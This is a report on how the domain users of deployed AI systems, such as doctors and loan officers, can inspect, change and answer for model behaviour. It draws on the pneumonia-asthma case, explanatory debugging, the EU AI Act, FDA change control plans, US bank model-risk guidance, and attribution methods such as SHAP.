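# Human-centred model governance: how users can inspect, change and account for deployed AI

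## What it means for users to govern a deployed model

Human-centred model governance means giving people who use an AI system in their own field, such as doctors, loan officers or caseworkers, the power to change how the system behaves, and holding them accountable for those changes. It is part of human-centred AI. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes this as an approach to design that aims to strengthen people's abilities rather than replace them, and that leaves people in the lead with the final say.

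In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers on a medical project trained models to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than everyone else. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that relied on it would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

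The researchers caught the fault before they used the models on patients. They knew several ways to repair it in their most accurate models, which were neural networks, but they set the networks aside because they could not interpret them and so could not tell what else might need repair.

Suppose, though, that a hospital had deployed such a model, and a doctor noticed an asthmatic patient with a reassuringly low score. The doctor could ignore the score and admit the patient, but the next asthmatic would get the same low score, perhaps on a night shift, with a doctor who trusts it. To correct the model itself, the doctor would have to find out that asthma lowered the score, gain access to the part of the system that produces the effect, and have the authority to change a tool that other doctors use on other patients. To answer for the correction, the doctor would also need evidence that it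 helped asthmatics without harming anyone else, and would have to be named as the person responsible for it.

### The system and the people around it

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. The model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 takes 46 facts about a patient and outputs a probability of death. The training data are the past cases from which a model learns, here 9,847 pneumonia patients whose outcomes the researchers knew. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model, which training adjusts step by step to reduce the model's error on the past cases. A simple model may have a single parameter for asthma, and if that number is negative, asthma lowers the predicted risk. A large language model has billions of parameters, few of which have a meaning anyone can identify.

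A deployed system is a model in real use, together with the pipeline that feeds it data, its instructions, its thresholds and its interface. Two hospitals can run the same model and treat the same patient differently if one admits patients above a 5% risk of death and the other above 10%.

The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer, here the hospital, is the organisation that puts it to use. The domain user, here the doctor, works with it in their own field of expertise and need not know any machine learning. The affected person, here the patient, faces the consequences of the result. Other writers divide these roles differently. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance, count a hospital patient or a citizen who applies for benefits as an "end user". For this report it is better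 to distinguish the doctor from the patient, because the doctor sees the score and might change it, while the patient suffers if the doctor gets it wrong.

### Where behaviour can change

An intervention is a deliberate change to a deployed system, meant to alter its behaviour. There are five places to make one:

- Training data: someone adds, removes or relabels past cases and trains the model again, so that it learns a different pattern.
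- Parameters: someone changes the numbers in the model directly, for instance by setting the weight on asthma to zero.
- Internal activations: these are the values that a neural network computes on its way from one input to one output, and a program can raise or suppress some of them while the model runs, leaving the parameters as they were.
- Written instructions: a language model can receive a standing text, such as a system prompt, which conditions its answers in every conversation.
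- Thresholds and rules around the model: the hospital can lower the score at which it admits patients, or decide that every asthmatic with pneumonia sees a specialist whatever the score.

Some changes to a deployed system alter only how the model's output is used, while others alter the model itself. A rule that sends all asthmatics to a specialist protects them and is easy to withdraw, but the underlying model still associates asthma with lower risk, and this error affects any other program that uses its scores. Retraining may remove the error, but it may also change predictions for patients nobody was considering.

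Changes also differ in how long they last. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" in a narrower sense, for a change that lapses after a time or an event, and calls a lasting change to the system a "reconfiguration". Herrmann's example is a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump is about to fail. She can reject the warning, raise the pressure threshold for this one case, or check whether the higher threshold would still have caught past cases in which the warning was right. The last option is a small test of a possible lasting change, and it requires only access to old records.

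### Control and accountability

Control is the ability to change the system, while accountability is the ability to explain the change and answer for it. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, divides accountability into answerability and auditability. It says answerability requires an unbroken chain of responsible people from a system's first design to its results.

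Users can have control over a model without accountability. Suppose the staff of a ward share one administrator login to the pneumonia system, and someone uses it to raise the admission threshold during a busy week, so the ward admits fewer patients. A month later, nobody can say who made the change, or whether the reason was medical or a shortage of beds.

The reverse also happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing AI agent that proposes freezing customers' accounts, and a human reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day, or about one every minute and a half over eight hours. When the freezes turn out to be wrong, the reviewer has approved every one. The book calls this position a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure without the authority or information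 to prevent it. It concludes that the lender remains responsible and that the approvals are evidence of a badly designed check, but concedes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the agent's reviewer.

The reviewer lacks discretion. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that people who answer for an organisation's results need room to decide and something to lose, and that people in a crumple zone have only something to lose. An employer can fix this by giving the reviewer real powers and the time to use them. Alternatively, it can move the responsibility to the role that already holds the controls, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. That book observes that blame after an incident tends to fall on whoever approved the action or happened to be on call.

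### Where the ideas come from

Research on user control developed largely separately from research on accountability. Work on control began with interactive machine learning, a term that Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen popularised in 2003. Their system divided images into regions. A user marked a few areas, the system trained on the marks and showed its result, and the user corrected the mistakes and trained it again, in quick cycles. This let people without technical training shape a model, but it did not show them why the model made mistakes. As Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, a user of such a system can only guess at the model's logic from changes in its behaviour, which makes it hard to know what correction to give next.

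In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) proposed explanatory debugging as a remedy. The system shows the reasons for each prediction, and the user corrects those reasons. The explanations should be true to the model and complete, without overwhelming the user. The user should be able to act on the explanation itself, for example by dragging a bar that shows how much a word counts, and to reverse any change. The system should always honour feedback, because people stop giving it once it seems to have no effect. It should also show the effects of each correction, even small ones.

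Honouring feedback turns out to take some arithmetic. The team's prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into folders with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that works from how often each word has turned up in each folder. It estimates the probability of a word in a folder as

(p + F) / (P + T)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages and T is the count of all words there. The term p is a number of imaginary occurrences, normally 1, which keeps the estimate from being zero, and P is the sum of these imaginary occurrences over the whole vocabulary. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, the program raises p. Take a vocabulary of 50 words and a hockey folder with 200 word occurrences, of which "goalie" accounts for 3. The estimate is 4/250, or 1.6%. If the user raises p to 11, it becomes 14/260, or 5.4%. Now let the folder grow tenfold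 while p stays put. The estimate drops to 41/2,060, about 2%, when with no correction at all it would have been 1.5%. The user's correction has all but vanished, and nobody decided that it should. EluciDebug avoids this by scaling up the imaginary counts in step with the real ones.

The team tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to teach a classifier to tell hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from ten labelled examples. Forty people used the full EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The EluciDebug group understood the classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, against 10.4 for the other group. Their classifiers were also better, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.85 against 0.77. They achieved this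 with fewer labels, an average of 47 messages each against 182.

But those classifiers used only a short list of words. When the researchers recomputed the results with every word in the labelled messages, the participants who only labelled messages scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. So where labels are easy to get, a lot of simple feedback can work better than a little informed feedback. The gain in understanding was also uneven. The EluciDebug group averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on the part of the test about how folder size affected the predictions.

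The study is good evidence that ordinary people can correct a simple model through its explanations. It is weaker evidence about accountability, because nobody in it had to justify a correction and no third party was affected by one. The principle of always honouring feedback suits a private mailbox, but in a hospital, a system that immediately applied every doctor's correction would let one doctor change the care of another doctor's patients. The principles have also proved hard to satisfy together, and Teso and colleagues found no general method that met them all.

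Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues that a system can have high levels of both automation and human control. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists fifteen structures on three levels. Engineering teams keep audit trails and test for bias. Organisations report failures and near misses and set up internal review boards. Outside bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers oversee the industry. The list is thorough on holding institutions to account, but nothing on it gives the domain user a way to change the model, and the closest entry is "explainable user interfaces".

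Philosophers of meaningful human control try to connect control with responsibility. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many states agreed that humans must keep such control but few could define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person may be there only to press a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

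The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. They give the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf. The asthma rule has the same defect, because the model tracked the treatment that patients had received, when doctors needed it to track the danger the patients were in.

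Tracking does not specify whose reasons count, and philosophers still disagree about it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises one worry, that if a good reason is a reason for anyone at all, a system's responsiveness to good reasons cannot settle who is responsible for it. Whose reasons count also matters in practice. In the 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana described the unrepaired pneumonia model as a good one for health insurers, who presumably want to know which patients will die given the care they usually get. The model needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. A domain user who reports a fault therefore has to state the purpose for which the model is faulty.

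The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets the condition, even if the chain of command is clear. The same could easily happen in a hospital if a provider's engineer knows about the asthma weight but assumes that doctors will allow for it, and a doctor accepts responsibility but has never heard of the weight.

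Tracing is a weaker requirement than governance by users, because an engineer at the provider could satisfy it alone even if the doctor could change nothing. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add two duties that come closer to user governance. Users must check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers must not make that check unduly hard.

### The steps of an accountable change

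If the doctor is to correct the pneumonia model and answer for the correction, the work falls into this order.

1. Settle who may change what. The hospital decides in advance whether a doctor may alter the model, or may only propose a change for someone else to approve, and who rules when they disagree. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research, lists the choice of reviewers and the handling of disagreements among the questions still open.
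2. Find the fault. The doctor establishes that asthma lowers the score across many patients, and that one odd case is not the whole story.
3. Choose where to intervene, whether in the data, the parameters, the activations, the instructions or the rules around the model.
4. Test the change and justify it. The test has to cover asthmatics and everyone else. The same review warns that technical staff may judge a model by its average performance, while domain staff look at whether individual cases cross the line for action, so the two can read one result differently.
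5. Record what changed, who changed it, when, on whose authority and with what effect, in enough detail for an outsider to review it.
6. Tell the other users, who may have learned to allow for the old behaviour and would otherwise correct for it twice.
7. Watch the results, and undo the change if it fails. For this the hospital must have kept the earlier version. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) recommends that systems let health workers track and revert their own changes, much as programmers do with code.

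## Deciding who may change what, and what the law requires

A doctor who wants to correct the pneumonia model needs to know whether the hospital lets doctors change it, and if not, whom to ask. The hospital can decide most of this itself, but the law on AI and medical devices attaches duties to some changes. In Europe, a hospital that substantially alters a model can legally become its provider.

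### Four jobs in every change

Each change needs a proposer, a reviewer, an approver and a releaser. The proposer describes the fault and the remedy. The reviewer checks the evidence and looks for harm that the proposer missed. The approver accepts the remaining risk on the hospital's behalf and answers for it later. The releaser puts the change into live use and makes sure the live version is the one the reviewer tested.

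The doctor who noticed the asthmatic patient is the obvious person to propose a change, but noticing such cases also makes the doctor a poor reviewer. Doctors remember the patients a model got wrong and have little reason to think about the model when it gets a patient right, so they may well overestimate how often it fails. A doctor who has argued for a change also wants it to work. Approving the change requires different knowledge, because a lower admission threshold uses up beds and nurses that the doctor does not manage. When one person does all four jobs, nobody else can catch an early mistake before it affects a patient.

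American bank supervisors have worked on this problem for longer than most. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who know the subject, are independent, and have enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A junior analyst who reviews the boss's model may have the knowledge but lacks the independence and standing. The guidance also warns that model builders and validators may have conflicting incentives.

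It adds that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure. This warning is useful because separation of roles is easy to fake. In the loan-servicing example, the human reviewer was quite separate from the AI agent, but that did not protect any customers.

A clinic with two doctors and a part-time technician cannot find four people for every change. If it has to combine jobs, the technician can release changes that a doctor has approved, or one doctor can both review and approve a change. Different people should still propose and review each change, even if the clinic has to send the proposal to the provider or a neighbouring clinic for review.

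### A hospital with three tiers

A hospital can sort changes into tiers and demand more evidence as the stakes rise. Correcting a spelling mistake in an alert, for example, shouldn't need a committee. The following example uses an invented hospital, and its committees show one possible way to divide the work. In every tier, any doctor may propose a change, and the IT department releases it.

| Tier | Example | Reviewer | Approver | Evidence |
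|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The alert "low risk" becomes "low risk; score may be too low in asthma" | Another doctor | The ward's lead doctor | A few colleagues read the new text and say what they would do; IT confirms that no other program reads it |
| Threshold | The hospital admits patients above a 5% risk of death instead of 10% | An analyst who had no part in the proposal | The clinical safety committee, with the manager responsible for beds | A replay on past patients, with results by subgroup; the effect on beds and on other systems that use the score; the limits in the provider's instructions |
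| Retraining | The hospital trains the model again on its own patients | A team from outside the department | The medical director, after consulting the provider | A comparison of the old and new models on patients whom neither has seen; legal advice on the hospital's new duties; a working way back to the old model |

A change's tier should depend on its effect rather than the kind of file edited. Replacing "consider sending home" with "send home" only changes the wording, but tired doctors may obey the new wording, so the change belongs in the threshold tier. A simple rule would be to move any change up a tier if it is likely to alter which patients get which care.

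Suppose the analyst tests the lower threshold on last year's 1,000 pneumonia patients. Of these, 300 scored above 10% and 420 scored above 5%, so lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% would have meant 120 more admissions. If 8 of those 120 patients died at home, the hospital would have admitted 15 more people for each death it had a chance to prevent. The committee, rather than the analyst, has to decide whether that is worth the extra beds. The change may be a good one, but the analyst should point out that it doesn't fix the original fault, because an asthmatic patient with a score of 3% falls below both thresholds.

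Retraining requires approval at the highest level because nobody can list its effects beforehand, whereas changing a threshold reclassifies a known group of patients.

### Tight and loose control

The main argument for letting users change more on their own authority is speed. A committee that meets once a month can leave a known fault in place for weeks while the model continues to score asthmatic patients. Users also know things that reviewers do not, and the banking guidance recommends drawing on their knowledge when a bank develops a model and when it uses one. People who cannot correct a tool may also work around it. A doctor who cannot remove the asthma effect may leave the asthma box empty, which corrects the current patient's score but introduces an error into future training data.

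However, a change one doctor makes to a shared model also affects other doctors' patients. If each ward sets its own threshold, patients with the same illness get different care depending on their ward. Some people who propose changes also have interests of their own. For example, a ward manager who is short of beds has an incentive to justify a higher threshold.

Public agencies have a further reason to control changes tightly. A caseworker who lowers the score at which a benefits claim goes to a fraud investigator has in effect changed the rule for every claimant. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that a US agency should have to go through legal process again when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies. No law requires this yet. Such a requirement could apply widely, since federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025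 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact.

How tightly a hospital controls a change should probably depend on how many people the change affects and how quickly staff would notice and undo a bad one. It also makes sense to treat stopping a model differently from changing it. Any doctor should be able to disregard a score, and a senior doctor on the night shift should be able to switch the model off, because the hospital can then fall back on ordinary medical judgement. Urgent changes can have an expiry date. The banking guidance accepts that a bank may sometimes need a model before it has finished validating it, and recommends limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. A hospital could likewise let the lead doctor route all asthmatics to a specialist, with the rule lapsing after 72 hours unless the committee confirms it.

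### When a change makes a new system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, though most of these duties take effect only in 2027 and 2028. High-risk systems include AI in products that already need a third-party safety assessment, as many medical devices do, and systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

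Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification, the change that upsets this assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the current wording. The change must come after the system is on the market or in service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial assessment. It must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

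The same change can therefore be substantial for one product and routine for another, depending on what the provider wrote down beforehand. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr considers this a likely substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. He does not settle whether smaller changes would qualify, such as retraining the model on the latest twelve months of applications or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. Retraining may shift performance between demographic groups, and a new cut-off may alter the system's risks even though the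 code and data stay the same.

The definition is difficult to apply to repairs because it refers to changes that affect compliance without distinguishing improvement from damage. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, is more lenient. As Schnurr explains, it treats a modified product as new only if the hazard has changed or the risk has risen, and it lets software repairs count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Removing the asthma error lowers the risk to patients, so under the Blue Guide it looks like maintenance. Based on the Act's wording alone, a cautious lawyer could still advise the hospital to leave the model unchanged. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the term in June 2026.

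Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same hospital keeps using the system. But under the Blue Guide, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, at the initial assessment, and described in the technical documentation.

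The most promising way to let users change a system lawfully is for the provider to assess the likely changes in advance. Suppose the provider of the pneumonia system assesses it at every threshold from 3% to 15% and reports the results for each subgroup. A hospital that moves from 10% to 5% then stays within what the provider foresaw. If the provider assessed only the 10% threshold, the same change raises a legal question for the hospital. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and that this choice determines who pays for any reassessment. A broader assessment costs the provider more at the outset but can spare hospitals the cost of reassessment later. Before buying, hospitals would do well to ask which range of thresholds the provider assessed.

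### What the Act requires of deployers

If a hospital does make a substantial modification, it takes on the provider's duties. Under *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, so does a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system. Schnurr notes that the same applies to a company that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use, for instance by building a job-applicant filter on top of a general chatbot.

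It makes sense that whoever controls a change should answer for it, but this rule can discourage repairs. A hospital that retrains a system to fix a dangerous fault may have to produce technical documentation and go through a conformity assessment, while a hospital that only reports the fault does not. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers of general-purpose systems into providers. Companies with an interest in where the threshold is set, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which he writes, but his concern is at least as reasonable for a small hospital without a legal department.

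*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, somewhat lightens the burden on a deployer that has become a provider by setting out what the original provider owes it. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, and it risks a fine if it refuses. A provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. As worded, this exception does not cover a provider whose system was high-risk from the start.

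Deployers that leave the system as it is have lighter duties. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires them to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and suspend its use. Article 26 expressly preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources, so a hospital can decide how to divide this work among its staff.

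Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, resist the habit of trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and stop the system. These requirements do not include the power to correct the model, so a hospital could comply in full while its doctors override the same wrong asthma score every night.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly so that people can identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These logs may show that scores changed in March, but Article 12 does not require them to record why someone changed the threshold.

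Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's copy of the text, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of purposes, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that refused a loan in March and changed its threshold in April must therefore be able to establish which threshold it used in March. The right covers credit scoring, but it covers a medical device only if the device's purpose is also on the list. Emergency triage is on the list, so a patient's right may depend on whether the pneumonia model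 is used in the emergency department or on an ordinary ward.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Very few of these duties apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were running late, and in July the European Union postponed the rules. They will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Articles 12, 14, 25 and 26.

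Articles 43(4) and 86 are in parts of the Act that the EU did not postpone, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But both cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. On the most natural reading, neither article has any practical effect before December 2027. A refused loan applicant might argue otherwise, since Article 86 refers directly to the list of purposes.

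The definitions and the bans on certain practices apply now. So does a duty on providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff, though they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Another provision that already applies allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if no other data would be adequate, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A bank whose loan officers suspect that the model treats an ethnic minority unfairly can use this provision to investigate, but the provision does not oblige it to. Medical device, data protection and discrimination law continue to apply in the meantime.

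The Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives providers a reason not to change old models. A pneumonia model with a known fault, for example, may stay outside the Act as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

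A manufacturer that changes a medical device in the United States may need fresh authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requirement is less practical for a model that its makers want to retrain every year than for a hip implant, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

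Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe an early design with two elements, the kinds of change that the manufacturer expects to make and the methods that will keep the device safe and effective. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024, which it reissued in August 2025, recommends three:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes. For the pneumonia model it might say that the manufacturer will retrain the model once a year on new patients and will not change its inputs.
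- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain, test and release. It might require the new model to detect at least as many deaths as the old one in every age group, and cancel the release if it does not.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A hospital cannot use such a plan to authorise its own retraining, because the plan is part of the manufacturer's submission and covers changes that the manufacturer makes under its own protocol. The guidance allows for changes that differ from site to site, so a manufacturer could include a step that adapts the model to each hospital's patients. The hospital might then supply the data and start the process, but it could not choose what to correct. If its doctors want the asthma effect removed and the plan does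 not mention it, they have to persuade the manufacturer to make the change.

### Model risk in American banks

Banks differ because a large bank often builds the models it uses, making it both provider and deployer. American supervisors relied on guidance from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when they replaced it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists three other texts that they withdrew at the same time, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

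The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It recommends that banks consider the frequency and scope of a model's changes when deciding how often and how deeply to validate it. If a model drifts from its expected performance, the bank should consider whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it, or to add an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output. When a bank adapts a vendor's model to its own needs, it should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

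The guidance does not mention overrides, the cases in which a loan officer sets aside the model's result, although the 2011 text did. The earlier text told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how those cases turned out. It added that a model often needs revision if overrides are frequent or consistently do better than the model. This was one of the few places where a regulator treated users' disagreement as evidence about the model. Banks should keep recording and tracking overrides, because doing so takes little effort and turns scattered individual judgements into grounds for proposing a change.

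The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover the loan-servicing agent. It also excludes simple rules with no statistical theory behind them. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### What the rules leave to the user's own organisation

The European and American device rules mainly govern changes by the provider. They require or reward planning changes in advance, and they assume that the organisation that built the system will do the planning. They give domain users oversight of outputs and a channel for complaints. Paragraph 7 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but does not mention later changes to the system. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the test of substantial modification is too coarse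 for users, because an update that the law permits can still change how a doctor should interpret the system's score.

Giving users control over a system may itself have legal effects. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including new arrangements for human oversight and transfers of control between provider and deployer. On this view, a hospital that gives its doctors authority over the threshold might have changed the system before any doctor moves the threshold.

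The table applies the rules to four changes. The entries in the European column apply once the high-risk rules have taken effect, and those in the banking column would apply if the same change were made to a model that scores loans.

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA change control plan | US banking guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor rewords an alert | Not substantial, unless the new wording alters the intended purpose or affects compliance | Does not cover it | Does not address it directly, though staff may use the model differently |
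| The hospital lowers the threshold in the vendor's settings | Not substantial if the provider assessed that range; otherwise uncertain | Does not cover the hospital's own choice, which is ordinary use if the device's instructions offer the setting | The bank should document, justify and evaluate the adjustment |
| The hospital retrains the model on its own patients | Probably substantial unless the provider planned for it; the hospital then becomes the provider | Does not cover it, unless the plan includes adaptation by site | The bank should validate the new model, normally before using it |
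| The vendor replaces the underlying model | Depends on the vendor's initial assessment; the vendor bears any new duties | Covers it only if the plan describes it | The bank should validate and monitor the vendor's product; a generative replacement falls outside the guidance |

Retraining counts as "probably substantial" because it can change accuracy for some subgroups, which is one of Schnurr's examples of a change that affects compliance. The case for calling it substantial would be weaker if the new data were similar to the old than if they came from a very different population.

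Each row covers one system, but hospitals usually run several. Schnurr describes a surgical department with systems from four vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how sensitive the patient's alarms are on the ward. System D allocates beds partly on the basis of C's output. The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. Taken alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores with a different meaning from those on which their vendors validated them. If A rates some elderly patients as lower risk than before, C gives them less sensitive alarms, although C itself has not changed. The hospital is best placed to see the whole chain,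 so its threshold tier should also cover updates from outside. Before the hospital accepts the new version of A, an analyst should rerun C on past patients with A's new estimates and count the alarms that would have come too late.

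## Inspecting a model to find what needs changing

Once the hospital has settled who may change the pneumonia model, the doctor with the suspicious score has to find out what is wrong with it. The doctor can examine how heavily the model relies on each fact about a patient, simple rules that approximate its behaviour, a summary of its training data, and individual cases. With a language model, the doctor may also be able to see its sources and can ask it to explain its answer. Experiments suggest that most of these views are more useful for checking a suspected problem than for discovering one.

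### Feature importance and Shapley values

A feature is one of the facts a model receives, such as age or blood glucose. Feature importance methods, also called attribution methods, estimate how much each feature contributes to the output. The best known, SHAP, approximates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the gap between the model's prediction for a patient and its prediction when every feature is unknown. It simulates an unknown feature by filling in values from other patients and averaging the model's predictions.

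A hypothetical diabetes model uses two features, glucose and body mass index. Its predicted risk for a patient is 10% with neither feature known, 30% with glucose alone, 16% with body mass index alone, and 40% with both. Glucose adds 20 points if it comes first (from 10 to 30) and 24 if it comes second (from 16 to 40). Its Shapley value is the average over the two orders, 22 points. Body mass index adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 8. The two values sum to 30 points, the difference between 10% and 40%.

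With n features, the value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The pneumonia model's 46 features form about 70 trillion possible sets. Because there can be so many sets, software usually estimates the values, although some kinds of model allow a faster exact calculation.

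The 22 points describe how the model calculated the risk, so a doctor cannot conclude that lowering the patient's glucose would lower the patient's risk by 22 points. High glucose may be a sign of the disease as well as a cause, and the model learns the association either way. Asthma, for example, would get a negative Shapley value in the pneumonia model, although having asthma does not protect a patient. The Shapley value for glucose doesn't even predict how the model would respond to a particular new reading, because it compares the patient's actual reading with an average over other patients' readings.

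Dashboards usually show one bar per feature, whose length is the average size of that feature's Shapley values across the whole population, ignoring sign. This can hide a fault like the asthma effect. Suppose asthma takes 6 points off the risk score whatever the other features are, and one patient in ten has it. The average prediction includes a tenth of that deduction, so asthmatics get a value of −5.4 and everyone else gets +0.6. The average size is 1.08 points. If age averages 5 points, the bar for asthma is about a fifth as long, and it doesn't show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. The doctor would learn more from the signed values for asthmatics alone.

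Another common method, LIME, makes many random variations of one case and fits a simple model to the predictions for them. Because the variations are random, LIME can explain the same prediction differently on different runs, as *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) notes in a review of earlier work. LIME and SHAP can also rank the features of one case differently.

### Rules, data summaries and single cases

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one, often as rules such as "if glucose is above 140 and age is above 50, predict diabetes". Rules are easy to read and dispute. However, rules that match the model on 97% of patients may differ from it on the patients who interest the doctor, so it helps to check how often the two agree within that group.

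A summary of the training data shows who is in it, how each variable is distributed, and which entries look impossible. A summary of the pneumonia data would have shown that asthmatics died less often than other patients, and a doctor might well have known why. But a summary cannot show whether the model learned the pattern.

Looking at the model's mistakes would have missed the asthma fault, because most asthmatics in the old records survived and the model's low scores for them were correct. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, discuss this kind of fault, in which a model is right for the wrong reasons. They took a set of film reviews, deleted every negative one containing the word "movie", and trained a model on the rest. On test sentences with that word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about what guessing would achieve.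 Those sentences made up less than 3.3% of the total, so the fault barely affected overall accuracy.

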